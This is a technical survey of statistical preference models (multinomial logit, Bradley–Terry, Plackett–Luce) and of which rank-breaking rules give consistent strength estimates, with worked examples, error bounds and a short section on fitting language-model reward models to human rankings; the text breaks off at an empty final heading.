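# Learning Preference Models from Partial Rankings: Rank-Breaking and the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives

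## Rankings, item strengths and the multinomial logit model

Preference models use people's choices and rankings to give each item a strength, a number that helps predict which items people will prefer. Psychologists built early versions in the 1920s, economists later applied them to decisions such as how to travel to the shops, and developers of large language models now fit them to human rankings of model outputs. Rank-breaking is a shortcut for fitting such a model, in which the analyst splits each ranking into pairwise comparisons and treats them as if they were independent. Whether the resulting strengths are right depends on which comparisons the analyst extracts and on an assumption about how people choose, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

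Suppose a rater reads four answers to one question, A, B, C and D, and ranks the best two, with A first and B second. Her ranking puts C and D below both but gives no order between them. Other raters see other groups of four from the same pool. The analyst wants to score every answer in the pool on one scale, including answers that no rater saw side by side.

The choice set is the set of items that a rater sees in one question. A full ranking orders all of them, while a partial ranking leaves some unordered. A top-m ranking is a partial ranking that orders the best m items and leaves the rest unordered below them. The rater above gave a top-m ranking with m = 2, and naming only a favourite is the case m = 1. Here k is the number of items in a choice set, d is the number in the whole pool, and n is the number of rankings.

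Partial rankings also come from data that weren't collected as rankings. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, infer them from star ratings and purchases. For example, a viewer who gives one film five stars and two others three stars has ranked the first above the other two, without ordering those two.

### From one choice to a whole ranking

The multinomial logit model describes a single choice. Each item i has a positive strength w_i, and a rater who picks one item from a choice set S picks i with probability

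P(i | S) = w_i / (sum of w_j over all items j in S).

If items A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, a rater who sees all four picks A with probability 4/10 and D with probability 1/10. The algebra is often easier with the logarithm of the strength, θ_i = ln w_i. Economists call θ_i the item's utility, and machine learning researchers usually call it the reward.

For a set of two items the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

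P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

A beats B with probability 4/7, or about 57%. This probability depends only on the difference between the two items' utilities. A difference of 1 gives the item with the higher utility a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from the items that remain, and so on down. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the probability of the ranking. For the order A, B, C, D it is

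4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133,

with a last factor of 1, since by then only D is left. The reverse order has probability 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7 = 0.0095, fourteen times smaller. Sorting the items by strength always gives the most probable ranking, but "most probable" can still mean rare: here it comes up less than one time in seven. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a probability distribution over all the orderings of a set and applied it to votes at elections.

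The probability of a top-m ranking is the product of the first m factors. For example, "A first, B second" has probability 4/10 × 3/6 = 0.2, which is also the sum over the two full rankings that begin that way (0.133 for A, B, C, D and 0.067 for A, B, D, C). More generally, the probability of any partial ranking is the total probability of all the full rankings that agree with it, as *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) explains.

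Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that a subset of items appears in a given order depends only on the strengths of those items, which matters a good deal for rank-breaking. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) gives the formula, which is the Plackett–Luce formula with the other items removed. In full rankings of all four answers, for example, A is above B with probability 4/7, the same as if the raters had seen only that pair. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether a rater ranked only these items or ranked a longer list from which the others were later deleted.

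### Noisy utilities

The same model has a second description, and it explains where the randomness might come from. In a random utility model a rater draws a noisy utility for each item,

u_i = θ_i + Z_i,

and ranks the items from the highest u_i to the lowest. The Plackett–Luce model is the case in which the Z_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that Z_i is at most z equals exp(−exp(−z)). This is a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right and a standard deviation of about 1.28.

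Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof that Gumbel noise produces the multinomial logit formula, and credits the result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley. If Z_i has the Gumbel distribution, then exp(−Z_i) has the exponential distribution with mean 1, the distribution of the waiting time until a random event that occurs at a steady rate. Now put T_i = exp(−u_i) = exp(−Z_i) / w_i. The item with the largest noisy utility is the one with the smallest T_i, and T_i is a waiting time for an event that occurs at rate w_i. Choosing an item thus amounts to a race between k alarm clocks, where clock i rings at rate w_i. The probability that clock i rings first is the integral over all times t of the chance that it rings at t and the others have not yet rung:

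∫ w_i exp(−w_i t) × (product of exp(−w_j t) over the other items j) dt = w_i / (sum of all w_j).

Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after the first clock rings, the remaining waiting times have the same distributions as at the start. In the resulting ranking model, called the Plackett–Luce model, the same formula therefore gives each remaining item's probability of taking second place, then third, and so on.

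The noise may arise because each person wavers, drawing new utilities at each question, or because people have fixed tastes that vary across the population from which the raters come. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that these two interpretations are formally equivalent when each person makes a single choice. Under the second, a strength describes a population, so an answer with a middling score could be one that everybody finds middling or one that divides people sharply.

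Louis Thurstone's 1927 model used normal noise instead of Gumbel noise, and its predictions for pairs are almost indistinguishable from those of Bradley–Terry. Yellott proved that, among models with independent, identically distributed noise, several distributions reproduce the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly for pairs, but only the Gumbel distribution reproduces the multinomial logit formula when people also choose from sets of three. A perfect fit to pairwise data would therefore still leave open whether the formula holds for a set of four.

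Yellott also gives a reason to find the Gumbel distribution natural. If one tray holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and another holds five identical copies of each, the chance that somebody takes a coffee should presumably be the same for both trays. Within the same family of noise models, only Gumbel noise meets this requirement.

### Estimating the strengths

Multiplying all four strengths by ten leaves every probability above unchanged, because the factor cancels from each fraction. No number of rankings can therefore distinguish the strengths 4, 3, 2, 1 from 40, 30, 20, 10. Equivalently, adding the same constant to every utility θ_i leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts choose one version by convention, usually by making the strengths add up to 1 or the utilities add up to 0.

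| Answer | Strength w | Scaled to sum to 1 | Utility θ = ln w | Utility centred on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 | 1.386 | 0.592 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 1.099 | 0.304 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.693 | −0.101 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.795 |

A score is therefore informative only when compared with the other scores. D's −0.795 places it below the other three answers but doesn't show that D is a bad answer in absolute terms.

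The standard way to estimate the strengths is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed answers most probable. For rankings, this means maximising the sum of the logarithms of the Plackett–Luce probabilities over all n rankings. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B and there are no other data, the estimate is w_A / w_B = 70/30, a utility difference of 0.85. With more items there is no such direct formula, but if each ranking is treated as a series of picks, then at the maximum the number of times raters picked each item equals the number the fitted model predicts. A computer finds the solution by raising the utility of items picked more often than predicted and lowering the utility of the others. Khetan and Oh note that the problem is convex for pairwise comparisons, single choices and full rankings, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the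 global one.

The data have to connect the items. If one group of raters compares only A with B and another only C with D, the utilities of A and B can't be compared with those of C and D. If A wins every comparison it enters, the likelihood keeps rising as A's utility goes to infinity. Khetan and Oh keep the estimates finite by searching only among utilities between −b and b, for some fixed b.

Some partial rankings raise a different difficulty, which is computation. Suppose a rater reveals which item is in tenth place and which nine are above it, but not the order of the nine. The likelihood of this one answer is a sum over all the orders that the nine might have had, and there are 9! = 362,880 of them. Khetan and Oh give this growth in cost as the reason why analysts resort to rank-breaking. (Top-m rankings escape the problem, since their probability is a single product.)

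An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true strengths as the data grow, provided that the model is correct. A relative frequency is the simplest example. If the true probability that a rater prefers A to B is 4/7, the observed share among 100 raters will typically differ from it by about five percentage points, and the share among 10,000 raters by about half a point. Maximum likelihood is consistent under Plackett–Luce, given enough well-connected comparisons. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, prove a stronger form of consistency, in which the largest error across all items shrinks to zero even as the number of items grows.

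Much depends on the condition that the model is correct. If people choose in some other way, maximum likelihood estimates usually still converge as the data accumulate, but to the strengths that fit the answers best on average. More data then make the estimate more stable but don't make the model more accurate. Even when the model is correct, rank-breaking can give wrong estimates if the analyst extracts the wrong pairs.

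### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Divide the multinomial logit probabilities of two items in the same choice set S. The sum in the denominator cancels:

P(i | S) / P(j | S) = w_i / w_j.

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so the ratio of two items' choice probabilities is the same in every choice set that contains both. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the example, raters pick A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 when they see all four answers, and 4/7 and 3/7 when they see only those two. Removing C and D raises both probabilities but keeps their ratio at 4 to 3.

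In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the multinomial logit formula from an axiom like IIA. Assume no probability is zero, and let w_i be the probability that a rater picks i from the full pool. By IIA, the probabilities in any smaller set S have the same ratios as the w_i, and they must sum to 1, so each equals w_i divided by the sum over S. IIA and the multinomial logit model are therefore equivalent. Daniel McFadden's work of 1974 made the model a standard statistical tool in economics, with utilities computed from measured features of the alternatives. McFadden also acknowledged its main weakness, which Gérard Debreu had pointed out in 1960, that the formula gives two near-identical alternatives too large a joint share.

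IIA can be tested even with pairwise choices. It requires the odds of A against C to equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. If 57% of people prefer A to B (odds of 4/3) and 60% prefer B to C (odds of 3/2), then the odds of A against C must be 4/3 × 3/2 = 2, which means 67% must prefer A to C. Larger choice sets add further constraints. Actual data seldom cover every subset of the items, or even every pair, so Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, worked out what the model implies for whatever choice sets a dataset contains.

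For rankings, Plackett–Luce assumes two conditions, which Han and Xu separate: single choices satisfy Luce's axiom (IIA), and a ranking arises from successive independent choices of the best remaining item. A rater could satisfy the first and violate the second. Suppose she ranks from the bottom, at each step discarding one of the remaining items with probability proportional to 1/w_i. For any pair, her behaviour matches Bradley–Terry with the same strengths as before, so pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish her from a rater who follows Plackett–Luce. For the set of four, however, she puts D last with probability 0.48, compared with 0.55 under Plackett–Luce.

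### From a table of strengths to a reward model

The discussion so far assumes a fixed pool of items and a table that lists a strength for each. Such a table cannot be used to train a language model on human preferences, because nearly every response the model produces is new and has no entry. Developers instead train a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual procedure, with OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as its example. Existing models generate several responses to a prompt, a human labeller ranks them, and the developer fits the reward model to the rankings by maximum likelihood. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses with high rewards.

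The same formulas apply with r(x, y) in place of θ_i. The probability that a labeller picks response y from a set is exp(r(x, y)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all responses in the set, and the probability of a ranking is again a product of such fractions. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a pre-trained language model computes from the prompt and the response, and the developer estimates only the weights. All prompts share these weights, so a ranking of answers to one question also shifts the scores of answers to others. The shared weights also let the function score a response that no labeller has seen, though the score is not guaranteed to be right.

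The freedom to add a constant is greater when labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount to all the rewards for one prompt then leaves every probability unchanged, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. So if a response to one question has a reward of 2 and a response to another has a reward of 1, we can't tell from the rewards which response is better.

A developer who trains a reward model in this way also assumes that the labellers' choices satisfy IIA, whether or not anybody has tested this. The network computes each reward from only the prompt and one response, so the predicted odds between two responses are the same whatever other responses the labeller saw.

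## Which pairwise comparisons can be extracted from a ranking

If a rater ranks A first and B second out of four answers, then A beats B, C and D, and B beats C and D. That gives five pairwise comparisons, with only C against D missing. Adding up these comparisons across all the rankings gives a count of how often each item beat each other item, and any program that fits the Bradley–Terry model can use those counts.

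For a top-m ranking of k items, the item in first place beats the k − 1 others, the item in second place beats k − 2, and so on down to the m-th, which beats k − m. The total is

(k − 1) + (k − 2) + … + (k − m) = m(2k − m − 1)/2.

With k = 4 and m = 2, this gives five pairs. A rater who names only a favourite among the four items gives three pairs, and one who ranks all four gives six. A full ranking of ten items gives 45.

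The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. The Bradley–Terry fit treats 45 pairs from one rater like single judgements from 45 raters, so its error bars are too narrow. This dependence alone doesn't bias the estimates, but the analyst's choice of which pairs to keep can.

### Rules for breaking a ranking

In 2013 Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, described each rule for extracting pairs as a set of pairs of positions, and called such a rule a breaking. If the set contains the pair 1–3, the analyst goes through every ranking and records a win for whichever item came first over whichever came third. The rule mentions only positions, so the same two items may supply a comparison in one ranking and none in the next. The table gives the main breakings. (The usual names are "top-k",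 "bottom-k" and "position-k", but k is already the size of the choice set here.)

| Breaking | Pairs of positions used | Example with four items |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 |
| Top-m | All that include one of the first m positions | m = 2: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 |
| Bottom-m | All within the last m positions | m = 2: 3–4 |
| Position-p | Position p with each lower position | p = 2: 2–3, 2–4 |
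| Adjacent | Each position with the next | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 |

Top-m breaking uses exactly the pairs that a top-m ranking shows. The other partial breakings make sense even when the analyst has full rankings, because counting pairs takes time. Full breaking of a ten-item ranking produces 45 pairs, while adjacent breaking produces nine. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, point out that this counting can become the slowest part of the calculation when there are many rankings. Adjacent breaking also looks harmless, since its nine pairs are enough to reconstruct the whole ranking.

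### The ratio condition

Let N_ij be the expected share of rankings from which a breaking extracts "i beats j". Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that, under the Plackett–Luce model, a breaking gives a consistent estimator if and only if

N_ij / N_ji = w_i / w_j

for every pair of items. Among the rankings in which the rule picks up both i and j, i must win with the same odds that the Bradley–Terry model gives it.

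The ratio condition is enough when the analyst fits by maximum likelihood, which chooses the strengths whose predicted wins match the observed wins. If the condition holds and the data are plentiful, the true strengths produce this match in every pair. The pairs need not be independent, because the argument uses only average counts, and dependence doesn't change how averages add up.

The 2013 paper used a different estimator, a version of the generalized method of moments, which chooses parameters so that certain averages in the data match their theoretical values. Here it looks for strengths that balance each item's wins against its losses:

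sum over j of w_j × (wins of i over j) = w_i × (total losses of i).

A win over a strong item thus counts for more than a win over a weak one. In one of the paper's examples, three items are ranked twice, as x, y, z and as y, z, x. The balancing strengths are 3 for x, 5 for y and 1 for z. For instance, x beats y and z once each, which counts for 5 + 1 = 6, and its two losses count against it by 2 × 3 = 6. Maximum likelihood on the same six comparisons gives roughly 2.1, 4.5 and 1. The two methods disagree on so little data, but both converge to the true strengths if the ratio condition holds.

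Position-p breaking satisfies the condition. To see this, follow a Plackett–Luce rater until she has filled the first p − 1 places. Let R be the set of items that remain and W_R the sum of their strengths. She now fills place p, and picks item i with probability w_i / W_R. Whatever she picks beats everything else in R, and these wins are exactly the comparisons that position-p breaking extracts. So if i and j are both in R, the breaking yields "i beats j" with probability w_i / W_R and "j beats i" with probability w_j / W_R. Different rankings leave different sets R at this point, so average over them:

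N_ij = w_i × (sum of P(R) / W_R),  N_ji = w_j × (sum of P(R) / W_R).

Both sums run over the sets R that contain i and j. They are identical, so they cancel from the ratio and leave w_i / w_j.

The proof needs IIA because the odds of i against j must be the same in every R. IIA also lets an analyst add up comparisons from raters who saw different choice sets. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) uses this property in an algorithm that searches for the best item in a pool. The algorithm first finds a fairly good item to serve as a reference and puts it into many choice sets. It then breaks the choices into pairs and drops any item whose win rate against the reference falls too far below one half.

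The other consistent breakings can be obtained by combining breakings or removing one from another. If two breakings have no pair of positions in common, the counts for their union are the sums of their counts. When both satisfy the ratio condition, so does their union. For example, if i beats j three times as often as j beats i in each breaking, the same ratio holds in the union. Removing a consistent breaking from a larger consistent one that contains it also leaves a consistent breaking. Top-m breaking is the union of the position-p breakings for p = 1 to m, so it is consistent. Full breaking is the union for p = 1 to k − 1, and bottom-m breaking is full breaking minus top-(k − m) breaking.

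That left open whether anything else would work, and the 2014 paper by Azari Soufiani and colleagues settles the question for Plackett–Luce: a breaking is consistent only if it is a union of position-p breakings. If it uses one comparison between an item and a lower-placed one, it must use the comparisons with all the items placed below. This is quite restrictive. Four items have six pairs of positions, which makes 63 possible breakings, and only seven of them pass. (Under a random utility model with normal noise only full breaking does.)

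### Why adjacent breaking fails

Adjacent breaking is not on the list, because it takes only one comparison from each position. Three items are enough to show the damage. Let a, b and c have strengths 3, 2 and 1. Plackett–Luce gives the six possible rankings these probabilities:

| Ranking | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/10 | 1/15 |

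Item a stands directly above b in abc and cab, with total probability 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.433. Item b stands directly above a in bac and cba, with total probability 1/4 + 1/15 = 0.317. The analyst therefore finds odds of 1.37 for a against b, but the true odds are 3/2 = 1.5. The error is larger for a against c. Item a stands directly above c in acb and bac (0.417) and directly below it in bca and cab (0.183), so the analyst finds odds of 2.27 instead of 3.

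With full breaking, a is above b in abc, acb and cab. The probabilities of these rankings add up to 0.6, so the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, the correct value. Item a is above c with probability 0.75, which gives odds of exactly 3. The next table compares several rules.

| Pairs the analyst extracts | a against b | a against c | b against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Full breaking | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
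| First place against both others | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Second place against third | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Adjacent breaking | 1.37 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| First place against second only | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| First place against third only | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

Comparing only first place with second makes the items look too similar, and comparing only first with third makes them look too different, but using both sets of comparisons gives the right odds. This is because a strong item that misses first place tends to come second, while a weak one tends to come last. When a comes first, c comes second only 1/3 of the time, but when c comes first, a comes second 3/5 of the time. Using only the first two places therefore lowers the estimated odds of a over c from 3 to 3 × (1/3) / (3/5) = 1.67.

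Adjacent breaking makes this mistake with first place but handles second place correctly, so its odds are in between. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to unlimited data of this kind gives estimated strengths of about 2.34, 1.74 and 1, which are in the right order but too close together. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that adjacent breaking is consistent only when all the strengths are equal.

Weighting some pairs more heavily than others can do the same harm. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) extends the rule to weighted pairs. Each position may have its own weight, but all the comparisons between that position and lower ones must carry that same weight. If an analyst weights first against third half as much as first against second, on the theory that close contests are more informative, the first-place odds of a against c drop to 2.5.

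The analyst can weight comparisons by item, but the weight can't depend on how high the loser ranked. Zhao and Xia allow any positive weight for the pair a and b, and a different one for b and c, provided that a's wins over b carry the same weight as b's wins over a. The ratio between those two sets of wins then stays the same. The analyst can also discard comparisons at random. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) considers raters who only name a favourite among k items, and breaks each choice by pairing the winner either with all k − 1 losers or with one loser picked at random. Random picking keeps the same fraction of every item's wins, so the odds stay the same.

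The choice among permitted weights still affects the result on a finite dataset, although the effect disappears as the data grow. Zhao and Xia give an example with two opposite rankings, abc and cba, where first-place comparisons have weight 1/3 and second-place comparisons have weight 1/2. Item b comes out 1.5 times as strong as each of the other two, whereas equal weights would make all three tie.

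In small datasets, dropping positions can also leave an item with no wins. Under position-1 breaking, this happens to any item that never came first, and maximum likelihood then pushes its strength towards zero even if it came second every time. Zhao and Xia show that the estimates are finite only if the extracted pairs contain a chain of wins from every item to every other.

### Partial rankings with gaps

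So far the rater has ranked either all the items or only the best m. Other partial rankings leave items unordered higher up. Khetan and Oh give an example with six items, here called P to U. The rater puts P first, then Q, R and S, then T, then U. She places Q above R but doesn't say where S belongs relative to either. This ranking gives the order of 13 pairs, and full breaking uses them all.

In Khetan and Oh's alternative, the analyst first looks for separators, which are items that divide all the others into those above and those below, with at least one below. P is a separator, with nothing above it and five items below. T is another, with four above and one below. Q isn't a separator because the rater never compared it with S, and U isn't because nothing is below it. For each separator, the analyst draws a rank-breaking graph that links only the separator to each item below it. P's graph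 has five links and T's has one, so the analyst keeps six of the 13 comparisons. She discards Q over R and S over T, for example, although the rater stated both.

As explained above, all pairs from one separator must have equal weight because the separator is at a known position p and its graph is a position-p breaking. Pairs from different separators may have different weights, and Khetan and Oh work out which weights give the smallest error.

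Keeping every true comparison can distort the estimated odds. If the items a, b and c again have strengths 3, 2 and 1, and each rater names only the worst, raters name c with probability 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583, b with probability 0.267 and a with probability 0.15. Full breaking turns "c is worst" into two comparisons, a over c and b over c. The odds of a against c are therefore 0.583/0.15 = 3.89 instead of 3. The odds of a against b are 1.78 instead of 1.5, and those of b against c are 2.19 instead of 2.

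This error is harder to spot than the one from adjacent breaking, because testing the model's fit will not reveal it, however many raters there are. The three odds are consistent (1.78 × 2.19 = 3.89), so a Bradley–Terry model with strengths 3.89, 2.19 and 1 fits the extracted pairs exactly.

Full breaking, which extracts every pair whose order the ranking shows, is consistent for full rankings but can be inconsistent for partial ones. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove consistency for full rankings, while Khetan and Oh call full breaking inconsistent when it is applied to partial rankings. In a full ranking, full breaking compares the item in each position with all the items below it, so it is a union of position-p breakings. If a partial ranking names only the worst of three items, the available pairs are 1–3 and 2–3. The breaking then compares the first-place item with the third but not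 with the second, which makes it inconsistent.

Full breaking is safe for top-m rankings because it extracts the same pairs as separator-based breaking. The only items known to rank above any others are the m that the rater put in order, and each of those is a separator (except the last, if m = k). If raters instead order only the worst m items, the analyst should keep only the comparisons among those m. This is bottom-m breaking, and it yields no comparisons when m = 1.

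Some partial rankings have no separators. Suppose a rater sorts six items into a best two, a middle three and a worst one, with no order inside the groups. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) generalises rank-breaking to compare groups instead of single items. Their longer treatment, *Generalized Rank-Breaking*, gives an example like this, from which the analyst extracts two comparisons: the best two over the other four, and the middle three over the worst one. The method again requires a sum over the possible orders of the upper group, so large groups still take a lot of computation. When the upper group has only one item, the method reduces to ordinary pairwise breaking.

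### When the report depends on the answer

Khetan and Oh assume that the form of the report is fixed before the rater answers. For example, the analyst asks for the best and fifth-best items, and the rater names them. Khetan and Oh do not consider the case where the form depends on the rater's preferences.

People don't all have to report their preferences in the same form. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* opens with four friends choosing among four restaurants. One ranks all four, another gives a top two, a third ranks three but knows nothing about the fourth, and the last picks a favourite from three. In the paper's model, the type of report is random and independent of the ranking. The probability of a report is then the probability of its type times the Plackett–Luce probability of its content. The analyst can ignore the first factor when estimating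 the strengths because it doesn't depend on them. This would be wrong if, for example, people know nothing about a restaurant because it looked too unappealing to enter.

Suppose that in the three-item example, c is a poor answer that raters find easy to place last. Raters who put c last report their full ranking, and everyone else names only a favourite. Each report is a proper top-m ranking, and the analyst extracts the pairs that separators allow. Item a beats c in 75% of reports and c beats a in 16.7%, so the odds are 4.5 instead of 3. For b against c, the odds are 4 instead of 2. The data contain all the rankings in which b beat c but only half of those in which c beat b, because raters who ranked c second, behind a, reported only a.

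Under Plackett–Luce, the odds are still correct if the length of a rater's report depends on what she has already reported. For example, all three odds are correct even if raters name a second choice only when their first choice was a. This is because the rater decides whether to continue before she chooses among the remaining items, and that choice follows the same formula as before. The odds can be wrong if her decision depends on preferences she leaves out of the report.

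Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, study a related problem, in which the ranking determines which items the analyst sees. They call this loss of information coarsening. In their main model, a rater ranks all the items, and the analyst sees only those at certain positions. In their example, three items have strengths 14, 5 and 1, and the analyst sees only the top two, in order. The true odds that the strongest item beats the weakest are 14 to 1, but among the reports that include both, they are about 3.2 to 1. The middle item beats the weakest in 83% of full rankings, but in only 56% of the reports that include both.

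This is the first-against-second comparison from the earlier table, and the analyst can easily correct it if she knows which items the rater saw. The item the rater left out lost to both of the others. Recording those two losses gives her a top-2 ranking of three items, from which full breaking recovers the true odds. She can't make this correction if the dataset stores only the ranked items and not the rest of the choice set.

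Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that, if the rankings follow Plackett–Luce and the choice of positions ignores which items occupy them, the stronger item of any pair wins more than half of the observed comparisons. Swapping the two items in any ranking that places the stronger above the weaker gives a less probable ranking, but the analyst sees the same positions in both, so the stronger item's wins outnumber its losses. Methods that use only the majority in each pair therefore recover the true order, given enough data. Copeland's method, for example, sorts items by how many others they beat by majority. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues have no such proof for the order that a Bradley–Terry fit produces, though in their simulations with three to seven items it did slightly better than the other methods.

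The simulations also show that the task is hardest when the analyst sees two neighbouring positions. The bias vanishes if each report comes from two positions chosen uniformly at random, since this amounts to choosing two items at random. In a test on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using one comparison per person, the estimates were closer to those from the full data when the two positions were random than when they were the same for everyone.

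The guarantee about the order depends on the model, and the authors give an example in which it fails. Suppose 80% of raters rank three items 1, 2, 3, while 10% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 10% rank them 3, 2, 1. If the analyst sees only which items came second and third, item 1 appears in 20% of the reports and loses every time, although 80% of raters rank it first. Coarsening that depends on the items can be just as bad under Plackett–Luce. If raters mention a certain item only when they place it last, it loses all its comparisons, however strong it is.

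## How accurate the estimates are, in theory and in simulation

Even a consistent estimator has some error on a finite dataset. The size of that error depends on how the analyst weights the comparisons, which items raters see together, and how much of each ranking they report. Almost all of the theory assumes that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly.

### How to weight the comparisons

Khetan and Oh estimate the utilities by maximising a weighted version of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. They take comparisons only from separators, the items for which every other item is known to lie above or below:

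L(θ) = sum over all rankings and their separators s of λ_s × [sum over items i below s of ln P(s over i)].

Here P(s over i) is the Bradley–Terry probability that s beats i, and λ_s is the weight on the comparisons from separator s. Khetan and Oh obtain their best error bound with λ_s = 1/(k − p), where p is the separator's position.

Take the rater who ranks A first and B second out of four. A is at position 1, so its three comparisons get weight 1/3. B is at position 2, so its two comparisons get weight 1/2. Her ranking adds

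(1/3) × [ln P(A over B) + ln P(A over C) + ln P(A over D)] + (1/2) × [ln P(B over C) + ln P(B over D)].

The weights for each separator add up to 1, so her first choice counts as much as her second. If every pairwise comparison had the same weight, her first choice would count one and a half times as much. That would overweight it, because she chose A over the other three in a single decision, which is weaker evidence than three separate comparisons.

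The weights matter most when choice sets differ in size. In one of Khetan and Oh's simulations, 1,024 raters listed their top eight out of 128 items, and another 81,920 raters named a favourite from a smaller set. When the smaller sets were pairs, the second group supplied 91% of the ranked positions but about 7% of the comparisons. Equal weights then gave a mean squared error roughly ten times that given by weights of 1/(k − p). The error with equal weights was about the same as if the second group's answers had been discarded.

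### How the error shrinks with more data

Let M be the total number of separators in all the rankings, which is n × m if every rater gives a top-m ranking with m below k. Khetan and Oh prove that, once M is large enough, the root-mean-square error of the estimated utilities satisfies

error ≤ C/(αγ) × √(d ln d / M)

with probability at least 1 − 3e³/d³. To halve the bound, the analyst needs four times as many ranked positions. The constant C depends only on b, the limit on the size of the utilities. The number α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the choice sets connect the items. The number γ is also between 0 and 1, and it approaches 0 when the separators are near the bottom of the rankings.

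If α and γ stay well above zero, the analyst needs a number of ranked positions proportional to d ln d. The factor d comes from the model's d − 1 free utilities. Khetan and Oh attribute the extra ln d to requiring that the bound hold with high probability. A simpler problem gives some intuition for it. If items are drawn at random with replacement, about 37% of them are still missing after d draws, and it takes about d ln d draws for every item to appear, which is about 7,100 draws for 1,024 items.

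The bound shows this scaling but is too loose for choosing a sample size. With b = 1, the constant C is about 22,000, so the guarantee only becomes informative with an impractically large amount of data. Actual errors are far smaller than the bound.

To define α, Khetan and Oh draw a comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a link joins any two items that some rater saw together. Each ranking adds its number of separators, divided by k(k − 1), to the weight of every link within its choice set. The spectral gap of this graph is the smallest possible value of

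sum over links of (weight of link i–j) × (x_i − x_j)²,

where the numbers x_i add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. Think of x as a change to the estimated utilities. If some change moves many utilities but barely alters the differences between items that raters compared, the data can't rule it out, and the gap is small. If the graph is in two unconnected pieces, the gap is zero. α is the spectral gap multiplied by (d − 1)/M, which makes its maximum 1.

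Random choice sets do nearly as well as a design that compares every pair equally often, for which α = 1. Putting one common item into every set also works well. A chain, in which each set shares only one item with the next, does badly, and its α shrinks in proportion to 1/d². To compare items at opposite ends of the chain, the analyst must add the estimated differences along it, and their errors accumulate. Khetan and Oh simulated such chains with sets of 17 items and between 129 and 2,049 items in total. When they drew the utilities at random, the error hardly changed with d, though the chain was the worst of the designs. The chain's error did grow with d when they chose the utilities to make the problem hard.

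Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) prove in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* that no estimator could greatly relax these requirements. Even if an analyst could see each rater's noisy utilities u_i and not just their order, the expected squared error summed over all items would, for some true utilities, be at least about (d − 1)²/(2nk). The product nk is the number of times that raters see an item, counting repeats, so it must be much larger than d for the estimates to be accurate.

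With random choice sets and full rankings, the full likelihood and full breaking both come close to this limit. For full breaking, Hajek and colleagues weight each comparison from a set of k items by 1/(k − 1), which keeps large sets from greatly outweighing small ones. Once nk exceeds a multiple of d ln d, the summed squared error of each method is at most a constant times d² ln d/(nk). This upper limit is a constant times ln d above the lower one, so no method can have a much smaller worst-case error. Both methods are therefore called minimax-optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

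The error shrinks at the same rate under a much more wasteful method, in which the analyst splits the k items into pairs at random, with no item in two pairs, and keeps only those k/2 comparisons. A ranking of ten items then yields five comparisons instead of 45. Only the constant factor in the error differs, but that can matter a lot to someone who is paying for the rankings.

### What rank-breaking costs

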